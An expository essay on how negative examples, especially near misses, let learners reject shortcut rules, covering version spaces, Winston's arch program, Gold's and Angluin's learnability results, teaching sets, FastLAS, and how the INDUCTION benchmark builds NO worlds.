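# Testing whether machine learners use negative examples to reject shortcut rules

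## Concepts, shortcuts and negative examples

In rule induction, a learner sees a handful of items labelled as belonging or not belonging to a category and has to work out the general rule behind the labels. The learner may be a person, a program that searches through logical formulas, or a neural network. Researchers have set machines this task since the early decades of artificial intelligence. In *INDUCTION*, Batzoglou (2026) showed language models several small worlds of objects, marked some of the objects in each, and asked for a single logical formula that picks out exactly the marked objects in every world.

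The concept, or target rule, is the rule behind the labels. A positive example is an item that belongs to the concept, and a negative example is an item that does not. A hypothesis is any rule the learner might adopt. We can treat a hypothesis as the set of items it accepts, so that "red" is the set of all red things and two differently worded rules that accept the same items count as one. A hypothesis is consistent with the examples if it accepts every positive and rejects every negative. The version space is the set of all hypotheses consistent with every example seen so far. Mitchell (1977), in *Version Spaces*, presented an algorithm that keeps track of this set and removes the rules that conflict with each new example. The work came out of Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy.

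A version space usually contains several rules, and some of them may be shortcut hypotheses, or shortcuts. A shortcut fits the examples seen so far and is easier to find or express than the concept, but differs from the concept on other items. In a toy example from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could therefore tell them apart by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, because the moons were smaller. It learned to use position, so it did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but dropped to guessing when the researchers moved the stars and moons around.

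A moon in the top right corner would have been useful in the training set. It is a negative example for the concept "star", but the position rule wrongly classifies it as a star, so a learner that fits its training examples would have to reject that rule.

### The coloured shapes

We can follow this process by hand with just eight objects. Each object is red or blue, square or circular, and large or small. The hypotheses are conjunctions of features, so a rule may fix any combination of colour, shape and size, or none of them. The concept is "red and square".

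The learner first sees two positive examples, a large red square and a small red square. Because they differ in size, a rule that requires a particular size cannot accept both. The rule can require red or allow any colour, and it can require a square or allow any shape. This leaves four rules: "anything", "red", "square" and "red and square". All but the last are surviving shortcuts, meaning shortcuts consistent with every example shown so far.

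The learner now sees a negative example, which eliminates exactly those rules that accept it. Which rules remain therefore depends on the object shown. Each row of the table starts again from the four rules.

| Negative shown | Differs from the small red square in | Rules removed | Rules left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small blue circle | colour and shape | "anything" | "red", "square", "red and square" |
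| Small red circle | shape | "anything", "red" | "square", "red and square" |
| Small blue square | colour | "anything", "square" | "red", "red and square" |
| Small red circle and small blue square | one feature each | "anything", "red", "square" | "red and square" |

The small blue circle is a far negative, an item so unlike the positives that most shortcuts reject it too. Adding the large blue circle would change nothing. The small red circle and the small blue square are near-miss negatives (also called hard or near-boundary negatives), which differ from a positive in one or a few relevant respects, here exactly one. A near miss that differs only in shape eliminates the rules that leave shape open. It doesn't eliminate "square", which already rejects circles, so the learner needs both near misses to eliminate the shortcuts.

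Variants of this example appear in teaching. Mooney's lecture slides *Classification (Categorization)*, from the University of Texas at Austin, use two red circles of different sizes as positive examples, with a small red triangle and a large blue circle as negatives. Both negatives are near misses, and "red and circle" is the only conjunction consistent with all four examples.

This result depends on restricting the hypotheses to conjunctions. If any set of the eight objects can be a hypothesis, there are 256 hypotheses. The two positives leave 64, and both near misses together reduce these to 16. How far a negative example narrows the choice therefore depends on which rules the learner can consider.

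### Winston's arches and Bongard's puzzles

The near miss comes from a program that learned to recognise structures made of toy blocks. Patrick Winston described the program in his MIT doctoral thesis, *Learning structural descriptions from examples* (1970), which Marvin Minsky supervised. Minsky and Papert's *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence* (1971) goes through one of the program's lessons scene by scene.

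The program turns each scene into a network of objects and relations, such as contact and support. Scene 1 is an arch, with one block lying across two uprights, and the program stores the network under that name. In scene 2 the two uprights touch. The program classifies this as an arch too, because the arch is the closest match in its memory. After the teacher rejects this answer, the program compares the two networks, finds the contact between the uprights, and adds a marker to its description that forbids contact. Scene 3 lacks the support relations, and the teacher says it is not an arch, so the program marks support as required. Scene 4 has a wedge on top instead of a brick, and the teacher accepts it as an arch. The program then finds the smallest stored class that contains both bricks and wedges, which is "prism". Its definition of an arch is now a prismatic body resting on two upright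 blocks that do not touch.

Unlike Mitchell's algorithm, this program keeps a single description and revises it. This makes a close negative example useful in a second way, because fewer differences could explain its label. If scene 2 had differed from the arch in five ways, the program would have had to pick the one responsible. It ranked differences by importance for such cases, but a ranking can be wrong. Minsky and Papert acknowledge that the outcome depends on which examples the teacher chooses and in what order, and that a bad order could permanently mislead the program.

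Three years before Winston's thesis, the Soviet computer scientist Mikhail Bongard published a hundred visual puzzles in which negative examples matter as much as positive ones. Each puzzle has six pictures that share a concept and six that lack it, for instance triangles versus other polygons. The solver has to name the concept.

Recent benchmarks often require less of the system. *Support-Set Context Matters for Bongard Problems* (Raghuraman, Harley and Guibas, 2023) defines a version in which the system receives a positive set, a negative set and a new query picture, and only has to say which set the query belongs with. This answer is easier to score, but it is weaker evidence that the system has found the rule, because random guessing is right half the time and a shortcut may also classify the query correctly.

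In one example from Raghuraman and colleagues, the pictures are photographs of people and the concept is "read laptop". Every photograph, positive or negative, contains a laptop. Someone who saw only the positives could reasonably settle on "laptop", but the negatives rule that out, so the solver has to look at what the people are doing. The researchers point out that a solver often needs several positives and several negatives together to identify the concept, whereas many earlier methods extracted information from each picture separately.

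### How a high score can hide a shortcut

Suppose a learner in the world of coloured shapes has settled on the rule "red". An examiner tests it on 50 red squares, 48 blue circles and 2 red circles, and it gets 98 of the 100 right. If the examiner replaces the blue circles with red ones, the learner gets 50 right with the same rule.

Collections of real pictures tend to look like the easier test, because most pictures have nothing to do with any particular rule. Steinmann, Wüst and colleagues (2026), in *COCOLogic-V2*, encountered this with MSCOCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, most of which are negative for all ten of their rules. The rule "Empty Seat" covers pictures that contain a chair or couch and no person. A giraffe on a plain is a far negative, and a system that only checks for furniture will correctly reject it. A person asleep on a couch is a near miss, which the same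 system will wrongly accept. When Steinmann and colleagues scored the near misses separately on their full dataset, every system except one did no better than guessing, though all of them had exceeded 80% overall balanced accuracy. The exception was a network given the correct list of objects in each picture.

New test items alone do not solve this problem. A held-out test checks the learner's rule on items it was not shown, but if those items come from the same source as the training examples, a shortcut can pass as well as the intended rule. The stars-and-moons network passed such a test. Geirhos and colleagues make the general point that it is impossible to tell the candidate rules apart by testing only on data from the same distribution.

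The examiner needs probe items, meaning test items on which the target rule and a named shortcut give different answers. Any red circle, for example, separates "red" from "red and square". The shortcut must be named because a probe for one shortcut may be useless against another. Steinmann and colleagues concede that a system could recognise their "Surf Trip" rule (equal numbers of people and surfboards) partly by the presence of water, and their near misses would not necessarily reveal this.

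### Three questions about a learner's rule

Once a learner has seen negative examples and arrived at a rule, an examiner can ask whether the rule is consistent with those examples, whether they changed the rule, and whether the rule is the intended one. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

A learner that always adopts the narrowest rule available picks "red and square" from the two red squares alone. Adding the small red circle and the small blue square as negative examples doesn't change its choice. The rule is the intended one and is consistent with the negatives, but the learner didn't need them to find it. An examiner who looked only at the final rule would wrongly conclude that the negatives had helped.

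A second learner starts from the rule "anything". After seeing the small blue circle, it narrows its rule to "red". The negative example changed the rule, and the new rule is consistent with that example but still wrong. If the learner sees both near misses, it might instead narrow its rule to "anything except a small red circle or a small blue square". That rule is no longer a conjunction, but many learners can represent it. It fits all four labels and accepts a large red circle.

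A learner can also simply fail, by continuing to give "red" as the rule after seeing a small red circle labeled "no".

Checking whether a rule is consistent with the examples requires only the rule and the examples. Finding out whether the negative examples changed the rule requires a comparison, most simply with a second run that leaves them out. This is easy with in-context learning, where a model learns from examples in its input while its weights stay fixed, because the examiner can delete the negatives and query the model again. If a network learned from the negatives by changing its weights, the examiner has to train a second network without them. Probe items and held-out tests provide evidence about whether the rule is the intended one, but no finite number of them can settle the question when the examiner cannot read the learner's rule.

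Winston's program is unusually easy to examine because the effect of each negative example is recorded in the program's description as a marker on contact or support. Even so, the last question is hard to answer for this program. Minsky and Papert say that essentially the same definition is not a perfect logical equivalent of an adult's idea of an arch, and that it contains no explicit idea of a passage or hole. The language models in Batzoglou's study sometimes failed in a cruder way. They produced long formulas that fitted every label by splitting into cases, and these formulas did much worse on held-out worlds than compact ones did.

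### Other uses of the word "negative"

Negative examples are easy to confuse with negation in language. The rule for "Empty Seat" contains a "no", but its positive examples are pictures without people. The rule "red and square" has negative examples even though it contains no negating word.

Several benchmarks test whether models understand words such as "not" in a sentence. *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested models that handle both pictures and text on tasks such as retrieving images that contain one object but not another, and found that the models often performed at chance level. *NegVQA* (2025) likewise reports significant limitations in 20 models. These results do not show whether a model would drop a shortcut after seeing a picture that the shortcut wrongly accepts. However, a badly worded prompt can make a test of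 that ability depend on understanding "not" as well. If a negative example is marked only by the word "not" in its caption, a model that overlooks the word will treat the example as a positive.

Low rewards differ from negative examples. In reinforcement learning, a system produces outputs and receives a numerical score for each. An output may score low because it is false, rude or too long, so a low score does not necessarily mean that any item falls outside a concept.

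Some research on language models uses "negative examples" to mean bad answers. In *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, Hamdan and Yuret (2025) apply the term to incorrect, rejected or suboptimal responses. In their experiments, plausible wrong answers taught a model more than unrelated ones. This is similar to learning from near misses, an idea they credit to Winston. But they measured whether the model chose the right answers to multiple-choice questions, not whether it could recover a hidden rule from labelled items.

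A negative test is different from a negative example. Some learners choose which items to ask about. Asking about an item that the current hypothesis accepts is a positive test, and asking about one it rejects is a negative test. Either test can produce a positive or negative example, depending on whether the answer is yes or no. For instance, a learner whose hypothesis is "red" makes a positive test when it asks about the small red circle. The answer is no, so the circle becomes a near-miss negative example.

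## When a negative example is needed

Negative examples cannot rule out some shortcuts. Suppose the concept is "red and square" and the learner has settled on "large red square". Every item this rule accepts is red and square, so the rule will never accept an item labelled "no". A small red square labelled "yes" would show that the rule is too narrow. A test designer therefore has to work out how the shortcut and the target rule overlap before looking for negative examples.

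The psychologists Klayman and Ha distinguished five possible relations in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing* (1987). In the table, H is the set of items the shortcut accepts, and R is the set the target rule "red and square" accepts.

| Relation | Example of H | Negatives that reject H | Positives that reject H |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is too broad (it contains R) | "red" | any red circle | none |
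| H is too narrow (it lies inside R) | "large red square" | none | small red square |
| H and R partly overlap | "large and red" | large red circle | small red square |
| H and R have nothing in common | "blue" | any blue object | any red square |
| H and R agree on every available item | "red", in a collection without red circles | none | none |

In Klayman and Ha's version of the last row, the hypothesis is correct. For a test designer, it may also be a wrong rule that differs from the target only on items missing from the collection. If the collection has no red circle, "red" and "red and square" fit every label equally well. The designer then has to add a red circle or accept that the test can't distinguish the two rules.

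One positive example eliminates any rule that shares no members with the concept, such as "blue". Further positives eliminate the rules that are too narrow or only partly overlap with the concept. Once the learner has seen every member of the concept, each surviving rule contains all of R, so any remaining shortcut is too broad and only a negative example can reject it. In the world of coloured shapes, two red squares are enough to reach that point.

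When a learner chooses its own queries and its guessed rule is too narrow, it needs a negative test, a query about an item the guess excludes, to find a positive example that rejects the guess. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) uses guessing games in which the opening items come from a narrow category, such as vertebrates, while the hidden rule is "animal". A player who guesses "vertebrate" has to ask about things outside that category, and a "yes" shows that the guess is too narrow.

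Even when some negatives could reject the shortcut, one picked at random probably won't. Suppose that out of 1,000 items, 50 are in the concept, 50 are in the shortcut and 30 are in both. A random positive rejects the shortcut 40% of the time (20 out of 50), and a random negative about 2% of the time (20 out of 950). Klayman and Ha showed that a random positive is more likely than a random negative to reject a hypothesis if the concept covers less than half of all items and the hypothesis is about the same size as the concept. If the shortcut covers the whole concept, no positive can reject it, so the designer has to rely on negatives. If each random negative has a 2% chance of rejecting the shortcut, twenty of them will all fail to reject it about two times in three.

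In *Training Neural Networks as Recognizers of Formal Languages*, Butoi, Khalighinejad and colleagues (2024) ran into this problem with strings of symbols. A random string is usually a negative example, but for many languages it looks so unlike the positive examples that the network can classify it without learning the rule.

### Learning from positive examples alone

In *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), E. Mark Gold worked out what a learner with unlimited time can achieve without negatives. Gold treated a language as a set of strings, so the results apply to concepts in general. The learner receives an endless series of examples and guesses the concept after each one. It identifies the concept in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. Gold compared a text, which is a series containing only positives and every member of the concept at least once,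 with an informant, which is a series containing every item, positive or negative, with its label.

With an informant, the learner can find the target by listing its hypotheses and always guessing the first one that is consistent with the labels so far. Any wrong hypothesis listed before the target disagrees with it about some item, and sooner or later that item appears with its label. Only finitely many wrong hypotheses come before the target, so the learner eventually reaches it and stays there. This method works for every class of hypotheses that one can write as a list, although there are exceptions if the learner has to be a computer program.

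With a text, the method fails because no positive example contradicts a hypothesis that is too broad. Gold proved that for some classes every method fails. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) gives a short version of the proof, which we can follow with whole numbers. The possible concepts are "only 1", "1 to 2", "1 to 3" and so on without end, plus "all whole numbers from 1".

An adversary shows the learner the number 1 repeatedly until it guesses "only 1". If the learner never makes that guess, it fails, because the series is a legitimate text for "only 1". Once the learner guesses "only 1", the adversary shows 1 and 2 until it guesses "1 to 2", then adds 3, and so on. If the learner gets stuck at some stage, it fails on the concept for that stage. If it never gets stuck, it sees every whole number from 1 up, which is a text for "all whole numbers from 1", but it fails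 on that concept because it changes its guess infinitely often. So every learner fails on at least one of these concepts, whatever its memory or biases. Labels solve this problem. If the concept is "1 to 3", the single label "4: no" rules out every hypothesis that is too broad.

Dana Angluin (1980) found the exact condition under which positive examples are enough. Each concept in the class must have a tell-tale, which is a finite set of its members that does not fit inside any narrower concept in the class. A learner that has seen the tell-tale can guess the concept without the risk that the right answer is a narrower one. If the class contains "all whole numbers from 1" and every range "1 to n", then "all whole numbers from 1" has no tell-tale, because any finite set of its members has a largest number n and fits inside "1 to n". In the class "multiples of 1", "multiples of 2", "multiples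 of 3" and so on, the number 6 alone is a tell-tale for "multiples of 6", since no narrower concept in the class contains it.

Every finite class meets Angluin's condition. To build a tell-tale for a concept, we take each narrower rival and pick one member of the concept that the rival lacks. The two red squares are a tell-tale for "red and square", so a learner that always guesses the narrowest rule that fits the examples can find "red and square" without negatives.

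Gold's theorem does not show that a small test needs negative examples. Johnson lists several similar misreadings in cognitive science. The theorem is about classes of concepts, so it is meaningless to call a single concept unlearnable in Gold's sense. It also allows the examples to arrive in any order and puts no limit on how many the learner may need. With a limit of n examples, a learner could fail on a class of just two overlapping concepts, because the first n examples might all belong to both. In a small test, negative examples matter mainly because many learners prefer a short, broad rule to a narrow one.

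### Noticing what is missing

A learner can also come to doubt a broad rule because of what it has not seen. If all ten positive examples are red squares, the rule "red" becomes doubtful, because ten random red objects would probably include some circles. Tenenbaum and Griffiths (2001) call this the size principle in *Generalization, Similarity, and Bayesian Inference*.

The calculation assumes that each positive is an independent draw from the concept, with every member equally likely. A hypothesis h with |h| members then gives each of them a probability of 1/|h|, and gives a series of n positives a probability of (1/|h|)ⁿ. "Red" has four members and "red and square" has two, so n red squares favour the narrower rule by a factor of

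(1/2)ⁿ ÷ (1/4)ⁿ = 2ⁿ.

Two positives favor "red and square" over "red" by 4 to 1, and ten favor it by 1,024 to 1. A Bayesian learner multiplies this ratio by the odds it started with. If "red" started out ten times as probable because it is the shorter rule, it still leads by 10 to 4 after two positives, but "red and square" leads by 16 to 10 after four. A designer who wants negatives to affect which rule such a learner favors should therefore give it few positives. "Red" remains consistent with any number of positives, and only a negative can rule it out completely.

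The factor depends on how the examples were chosen. If a prompt lists each object once, the examples are drawn without replacement. "Red" then allows six different pairs of objects and "red and square" allows only one, so two positive examples favour the narrower rule by 6 to 1 instead of 4 to 1.

Suppose instead that the examiner picks objects at random from the whole world and then labels them. The concept doesn't affect which objects appear, so every rule that fits the labels gives the objects the same probability. The factor stays at 1 however many positives appear, and the learner has no reason to prefer the narrower rule. But random picks also produce negatives, including the occasional red circle.

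The worst case is a biased supply of examples. Suppose the concept is "red", but the examiner takes all the positive examples from a box that happens to contain only squares. A learner that assumes the examples are drawn at random from the concept will favour the wrong rule, "red square", by 1,024 to 1 after ten examples, and more examples from the same box will make it more confident. This shortcut is too narrow, so the learner needs a positive example to correct it, such as a red circle labelled "yes".

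### How symbolic learners use negatives

Some programs reject broad rules by design. Mitchell's candidate elimination algorithm stores only the two edges of the version space, which are its narrowest and broadest rules. The program widens the narrow edge if that edge rejects a positive example, and tightens the broad edge if that edge accepts a negative one. With the coloured shapes, the edges move as follows.

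| Example shown | Narrow edge | Broad edge |
|---|---|---|
| Large red square, yes | "large red square" | "anything" |
| Small red square, yes | "red and square" | "anything" |
| Small red circle, no | "red and square" | "square" |
| Small blue square, no | "red and square" | "red and square" |

When the edges meet, one rule is left. The method relies on correct labels. If someone labels the small red square "no" by mistake, the program discards the target rule and cannot recover it.

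Inductive logic programming extends this approach to richer rules. Given background facts, a vocabulary for its rules and some examples, the learner searches for a logic program that explains the examples. Popper, a system described in *Learning Programs by Learning from Failures* (Cropper and Morel, 2021), tests one candidate program at a time and uses each failure to rule out others. If a candidate accepts a negative example, Popper drops it and every more general program. If a candidate misses a positive example, Popper drops it and every more specific program. For example, after finding that the rule "red" accepts a red circle labelled "no", such a system would also drop the more general rule "anything" without testing it.

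FastLAS, another such system, searches for the program with the lowest score. The user decides how programs are scored, usually so that the shortest program has the lowest score. D'Asaro (2026), in *An Unofficial FastLAS Tutorial*, gives FastLAS an eagle and a sparrow as examples, both winged and both able to fly. FastLAS could have used "winged" in its rule, but it returns "all animals fly" because that rule is shorter and no example contradicts it.

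Another of D'Asaro's tasks has two birds, Polly and Tweety, and Tweety is a penguin. A positive example records that Polly flies, and a negative example records that Tweety does not. From these, FastLAS learns that birds fly unless they are penguins. When D'Asaro deletes the negative example, FastLAS learns that all birds fly. The two runs differ only in that one line, so the change in the learned rule is due to the negative example.

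By default, FastLAS treats each example as a hard constraint and reports failure if no program satisfies them all. If the user attaches a penalty to an example, FastLAS may ignore that example. It minimises the score of the rules plus the penalties for the examples it ignores. In the penguin task, the exception for penguins adds one condition, which raises the score by one point. If the negative example, Tweety, had a penalty of 1, learning the exception and ignoring Tweety would give the same total, and FastLAS might return either rule. A penalty of 2 would be enough to make it learn the exception.

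D'Asaro also runs a task with two contradictory examples, one with a penalty of 3 and the other with a penalty of 1. FastLAS satisfies the one with the higher penalty, and when D'Asaro swaps the penalties, it satisfies the other. Penalties protect the learner against wrong labels, but they also let it keep a shortcut that a negative example contradicts, even when it has taken that example into account. A tester should check the penalties before concluding that such a system ignored its negative examples.

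The choice of negative example matters here as much as it did for the coloured shapes. In a small access-control task, a computer system has granted a request from a manager with high clearance and denied one from a staff member with low clearance. The denied request is a far negative, because it differs in both role and clearance. "Accept managers" and "accept high clearance" both fit the examples and score equally, and FastLAS returns the rule about managers. When D'Asaro adds a penalty for mentioning roles, FastLAS returns the rule about clearance. The examples are the same in both runs, so the scoring alone decides between the rules. A denied request from a manager with low clearance would have ruled out "accept managers" and left "accept high clearance" standing.

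### How many examples fix a rule

A designer can work out how many examples a rule requires. A teaching set for a concept is a set of labelled examples that rules out every other hypothesis in the class. Goldman and Kearns (1995), in *On the Complexity of Teaching*, studied the teaching dimension of a class, which is the size of the smallest teaching set for the concept that needs the most examples.

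The coloured shapes allow 27 conjunctions, because a rule can require either value of each of the three features or leave the feature open. When the rule is "red and square", the rules "large red square" and "small red square" are both too narrow. Each is rejected only by the positive example it excludes, so the teaching set needs both red squares. It also needs the two near misses, which reject "red" and "square". These four examples reject all the other rules too. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table.

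| Conditions in the rule | Example | Positives needed | Negatives needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "anything" | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 1 | "red" | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | "red and square" | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 | "large red square" | 1 | 3 | 4 |

The teaching dimension of this class is therefore 4. For conjunctions of any length over independent yes-or-no features, the number of negatives needed equals the number of conditions. Dropping one condition from a rule produces a shortcut that is too broad. Rejecting that shortcut takes a near miss, a negative that breaks the dropped condition and meets all the others, so every condition needs its own near miss. A test of a three-condition rule with only two negatives cannot reject at least one shortcut, and adding far negatives will not help.

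The number of examples needed depends on the hypothesis class. If any set of the eight objects can be a hypothesis, the teacher has to label all eight. These counts are for a learner with no preference among the rules that fit the examples, so a learner that favours narrow rules may need fewer.

When a test supplies a sufficient set of examples, a lack of information can't explain a learner's failure. *InductionBench* (Hua, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can infer rules that rewrite strings. It uses the related idea of a characteristic sample, a set of examples from which a known algorithm can recover the rule. One such rule changes "b" to "a" whenever it follows "ba". If the learner knows that each output letter depends on at most three letters of input, all 15 strings of up to three letters, with their outputs, are enough to identify the rule. OpenAI's o3-mini,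 a reasoning model from early 2025 that much stronger models have since replaced, struggled even with basic tasks of this kind, despite having enough information. The task has no separate negative examples and doesn't need any, because once the learner knows that "bab" becomes "baa", it can reject every rule that gives a different output.

### Pairs with hidden labels

A positive example can be paired with its near miss. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies what a learner can learn from pairs like this when it knows that the two items have different labels but not which one is positive.

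Without labels, pairs of items can fail to separate two rules. Suppose we pair a red square with a blue circle, and a red circle with a blue square. Both "red" and "square" fit exactly one item in each pair, so no number of these pairs can separate the two rules. A label on the red circle would. Li and colleagues prove that, when the data contain no errors, such pairs identify strictly fewer classes than positives alone do. For pairs to identify a class, the class must meet Angluin's condition, and for any two of its rules, either one must contain the other or the two must share a member and together cover every item.

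Errors can reverse the ranking. Suppose each concept is "everything except one item". If a series of positives may contain one mistake, a list of all the items is a possible series for every concept in the class, so the learner can't tell which item is the exception. But every correct pair of a positive and a negative contains the exception, because it is the only negative. The learner can count how many pairs leave out each item, and it will find the exception despite any finite number of wrong pairs. For a test with reliable labels, however, the designer should mark which item in each pair is the positive.

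### Generating examples and detecting errors

Gold's learner has to identify the concept, but a learner that only has to produce new members of it doesn't need negative examples. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) proved this for every list of infinite languages in *Language Generation in the Limit*.

Their algorithm is designed to choose a language that is too narrow rather than one that is too broad. It goes through the list and keeps the languages that are consistent with the examples. A consistent language is critical if it is a subset of every consistent language before it in the list. The algorithm generates a new string from the last critical language it has found. Eventually, the positive examples rule out every language before the target that does not contain the target. The target is then critical, and any critical language after it is a subset of it, so every new string is correct.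 The algorithm never detects that it has reached this point.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) makes explicit that this definition of success allows the generator to leave out part of the language. A generator for the concept "red" could produce red squares forever and count as successful. Charikar and Pabbaraju proved in *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that some tension between validity and breadth is unavoidable. In a test of rule induction, a learner's own correct examples are therefore weak evidence that it has found the concept, since a rule that is too narrow also produces correct examples.

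Checking another system's output is harder than generating output. Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, treat the set of true statements as the concept to be learned. A detector sees true statements one at a time and can check whether the language model would produce a given statement. It must eventually settle on a correct answer to whether the model ever produces a false one. They prove that this is possible from true statements alone exactly when the class of candidate concepts can be identified from positive examples alone. However, their example of a class for which detection is impossible, the multiples of each whole number, is wrong. That class meets Angluin's condition for identifiability, so detection is possible by their own theorem.

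If the detector also receives false statements labelled as false, detection is possible for every class on a list. A simple detector is enough. It reports no hallucination until it receives a statement that is labelled false and that the model would produce. Karbasi and colleagues present the result as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback. This claim goes further than the theorem, which assumes that every false statement eventually appears with a correct label. Human raters label only a tiny fraction of possible statements, and the simple detector misses the model's hallucinations until the raters label one of them.

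## Building negatives from the shortcuts that survive the positives

Random negatives rarely reject a shortcut, so a test designer can instead find the shortcuts that still fit the examples and build negatives that those shortcuts wrongly accept. Batzoglou's INDUCTION benchmark automates this in its contrastive task, a set of 200 problems for language models.

### Worlds, labels and formulas

A world in this benchmark is a small collection of objects with a list of facts about them. An object can have property P, property Q, both or neither, and it can stand in relation R or S to other objects. We can picture P as "red", Q as "striped" and R as an arrow from one object to another. The prompt lists every true fact, so the model can assume that any fact not listed is false. The prompt also lists the objects that have the target label.

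The model has to describe the labelled objects with a first-order formula. Such a formula states a condition on an object x, using the given properties and relations, "and", "or" and "not", and the quantifiers "there is an object such that" and "for every object". One example is "x is red, and there is an object that x has an arrow to". A formula matches a world if it is true of all the labelled objects and no others. Because the worlds are finite, a program can check each answer object by object.

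Each problem has seven or eight YES worlds and two or three NO worlds. Each world has seven to nine objects. The benchmark's generator plants a target rule in the problem. That rule determines the labels in the YES worlds, and some other rule determines them in the NO worlds. The model must return one formula that matches every YES world but none of the NO worlds. The prompt states this criterion and compares the task to Zendo, a game in which players look for a secret rule.

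A NO world is a negative example when we treat a world and its labels as a single item. A formula accepts an item if the formula matches the labels, and the planted rule rejects every NO world. Individual objects can also be negative examples, since any object in a YES world that lacks the target label is an ordinary negative example of the concept. A model that received only the YES worlds would therefore still see plenty of negatives.

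### From the planted rule to the NO worlds

The generator first chooses the planted rule from a list of candidates, each with one quantifier inside another. For example, one candidate is true of x when x has an R-arrow to an object that has an S-arrow to an object that is both P and Q.

It then lists traps, Batzoglou's term for rivals to the planted rule. Some are short formulas with at most one quantifier, such as "x is red". Others are mutants of the planted rule, made by dropping one of its conditions, swapping one property for another, or reversing an arrow.

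The generator adds YES worlds one at a time and tracks which rivals match all of them so far. Two to four rivals should survive this stage, including one or two mutants. Batzoglou settled on these numbers by trial, because a model can match the YES worlds too easily with a shortcut when more rivals survive, and the generator has little to build NO worlds from when fewer do.

Each NO world targets at least one surviving rival. The generator searches for a world in which the rival and the planted rule pick out different objects, then labels the objects according to the rival. If a model settled on this rival after reading the YES worlds, its rule will match the NO world's labels exactly, and its answer will be wrong.

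Batzoglou then filters out problems that a trivial formula would solve. The filters check single conditions, parts of the planted rule, and small quantifier-free combinations of conditions, though not every filter applies to every task.

The procedure doesn't guarantee that every rival is ruled out. Problems have 2.0 NO worlds on average, and each NO world has to rule out only one of the rivals that survive the YES worlds. If four rivals survive and each of two NO worlds rules out a different one, two remain. A designer who copies the method should keep adding NO worlds until no listed rival is left.

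### A miniature problem

We can build a small problem of this kind by hand, with three objects, a, b and c, in each world. The planted rule is "red, with an outgoing arrow". It is simpler than the benchmark's rules because it has only one quantifier.

| World | Red | Striped | Arrows | Labelled objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YES 1 | a | a, c | a to b, b to a | a |
| YES 2 | a, b | b | a to b, b to a | a, b |
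| NO 1 | a, b | none | a to c | a, b |
| NO 2 | a, b | none | a to b | b |

Suppose the list of rivals contains "has an outgoing arrow", "striped, with an outgoing arrow", "red" and "red, with an incoming arrow". The first fails in YES 1 because it picks out b as well as a, and the second fails in YES 2 because it misses a. The other two match both worlds, and "red, with an incoming arrow" is a mutant that reverses the arrow.

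We need a world where "red" and the planted rule disagree. In NO 1, object b is red but has no outgoing arrow. We label this world using "red", which selects a and b, whereas the planted rule selects only a. A model that answers "red" fails because its answer reproduces the labels in NO 1. We build NO 2 in the same way against "red, with an incoming arrow", which selects b where the planted rule selects a.

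The problem also passes the filters. No combination of "red" and "striped" solves it, because the only one that matches both YES worlds is "red", which matches NO 1 too.

Even so, wrong formulas can pass. One is "red, with an arrow to an object that has an arrow back". It picks out a in YES 1 and both a and b in YES 2, as required. In the NO worlds it picks out nothing, which doesn't match their labels, also as required. Another is "red, provided that some object in the world is striped". This is the shortcut "red" with an added condition that makes it pick out nothing in the NO worlds.

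These formulas pass the scoring because a formula only has to be wrong about one object, any object, in each NO world. If we relabel NO 1 with the planted rule, so that only a carries the label, and turn it into a YES world, four formulas fail on it. "Red" fails because it picks out both a and b. "Red, with an incoming arrow" and both of the wrong formulas above fail because they pick out nothing.

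This difference grows with the number of objects in the world. Eight objects can be labelled in 2⁸ = 256 ways, so a formula that labelled them at random would match a YES world once in 256 times but avoid matching a NO world 255 times in 256. A NO world therefore helps rule out the rival that supplied its labels and formulas that behave like that rival, but almost none of the others.

### Counterexample-guided synthesis

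Batzoglou took the idea from counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, a method for generating programs automatically. *A Theory of Formal Synthesis via Inductive Learning* (Jha and Seshia, 2015) describes its original use in program sketching. A programmer writes a partial program, called a sketch, along with a reference program that gives the right answers, and the method searches for a way to complete the sketch.

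*CounterExample Guided Neural Synthesis* (2020) explains that the search alternates between two phases. A synthesiser proposes a program that is correct on a short list of inputs. A verifier then looks for any input on which the program is wrong. If it finds one, it adds that input to the list, and the synthesiser must propose a program correct on the longer list. If there is no such input, the program is correct and the search ends.

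Suppose we want a program that returns the larger of two numbers, x and y. The search could go as follows.

| Round | Proposed program | Input on which it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | return x | x = 0, y = 1 |
| 2 | return y | x = 1, y = 0 |
| 3 | return x + y | x = 1, y = 1 |
| 4 | return x if x is at least y, otherwise y | none |

Each of the first three programs was a surviving shortcut when the synthesiser proposed it. "Return x + y" is right on both inputs collected by then. A random pair of large numbers would have exposed it immediately, but the verifier doesn't have to find such a pair by chance.

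The method always finds the correct program if the list of candidates is finite and contains it. In *Are There Good Mistakes?* (2014), Jha and Seshia asked whether better counterexamples would help without that guarantee. They proved that always choosing the smallest counterexample does not extend the method to any new class of programs. When they limited each counterexample by the examples already used, the method gained some classes and lost others. These results concern what the method can eventually find, so they don't show how to reject the most shortcuts with two or three negatives.

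INDUCTION differs from this method in two ways that matter for a test. First, the method's verifier responds to the program that the synthesiser has just proposed, whereas Batzoglou's generator builds all its worlds in advance from a list of shortcuts that a model is predicted to try, so a shortcut missing from the list can survive. Second, each counterexample gives the synthesiser a correct answer that its later programs must match, whereas a model learns from a NO world only that one particular set of labels is wrong.

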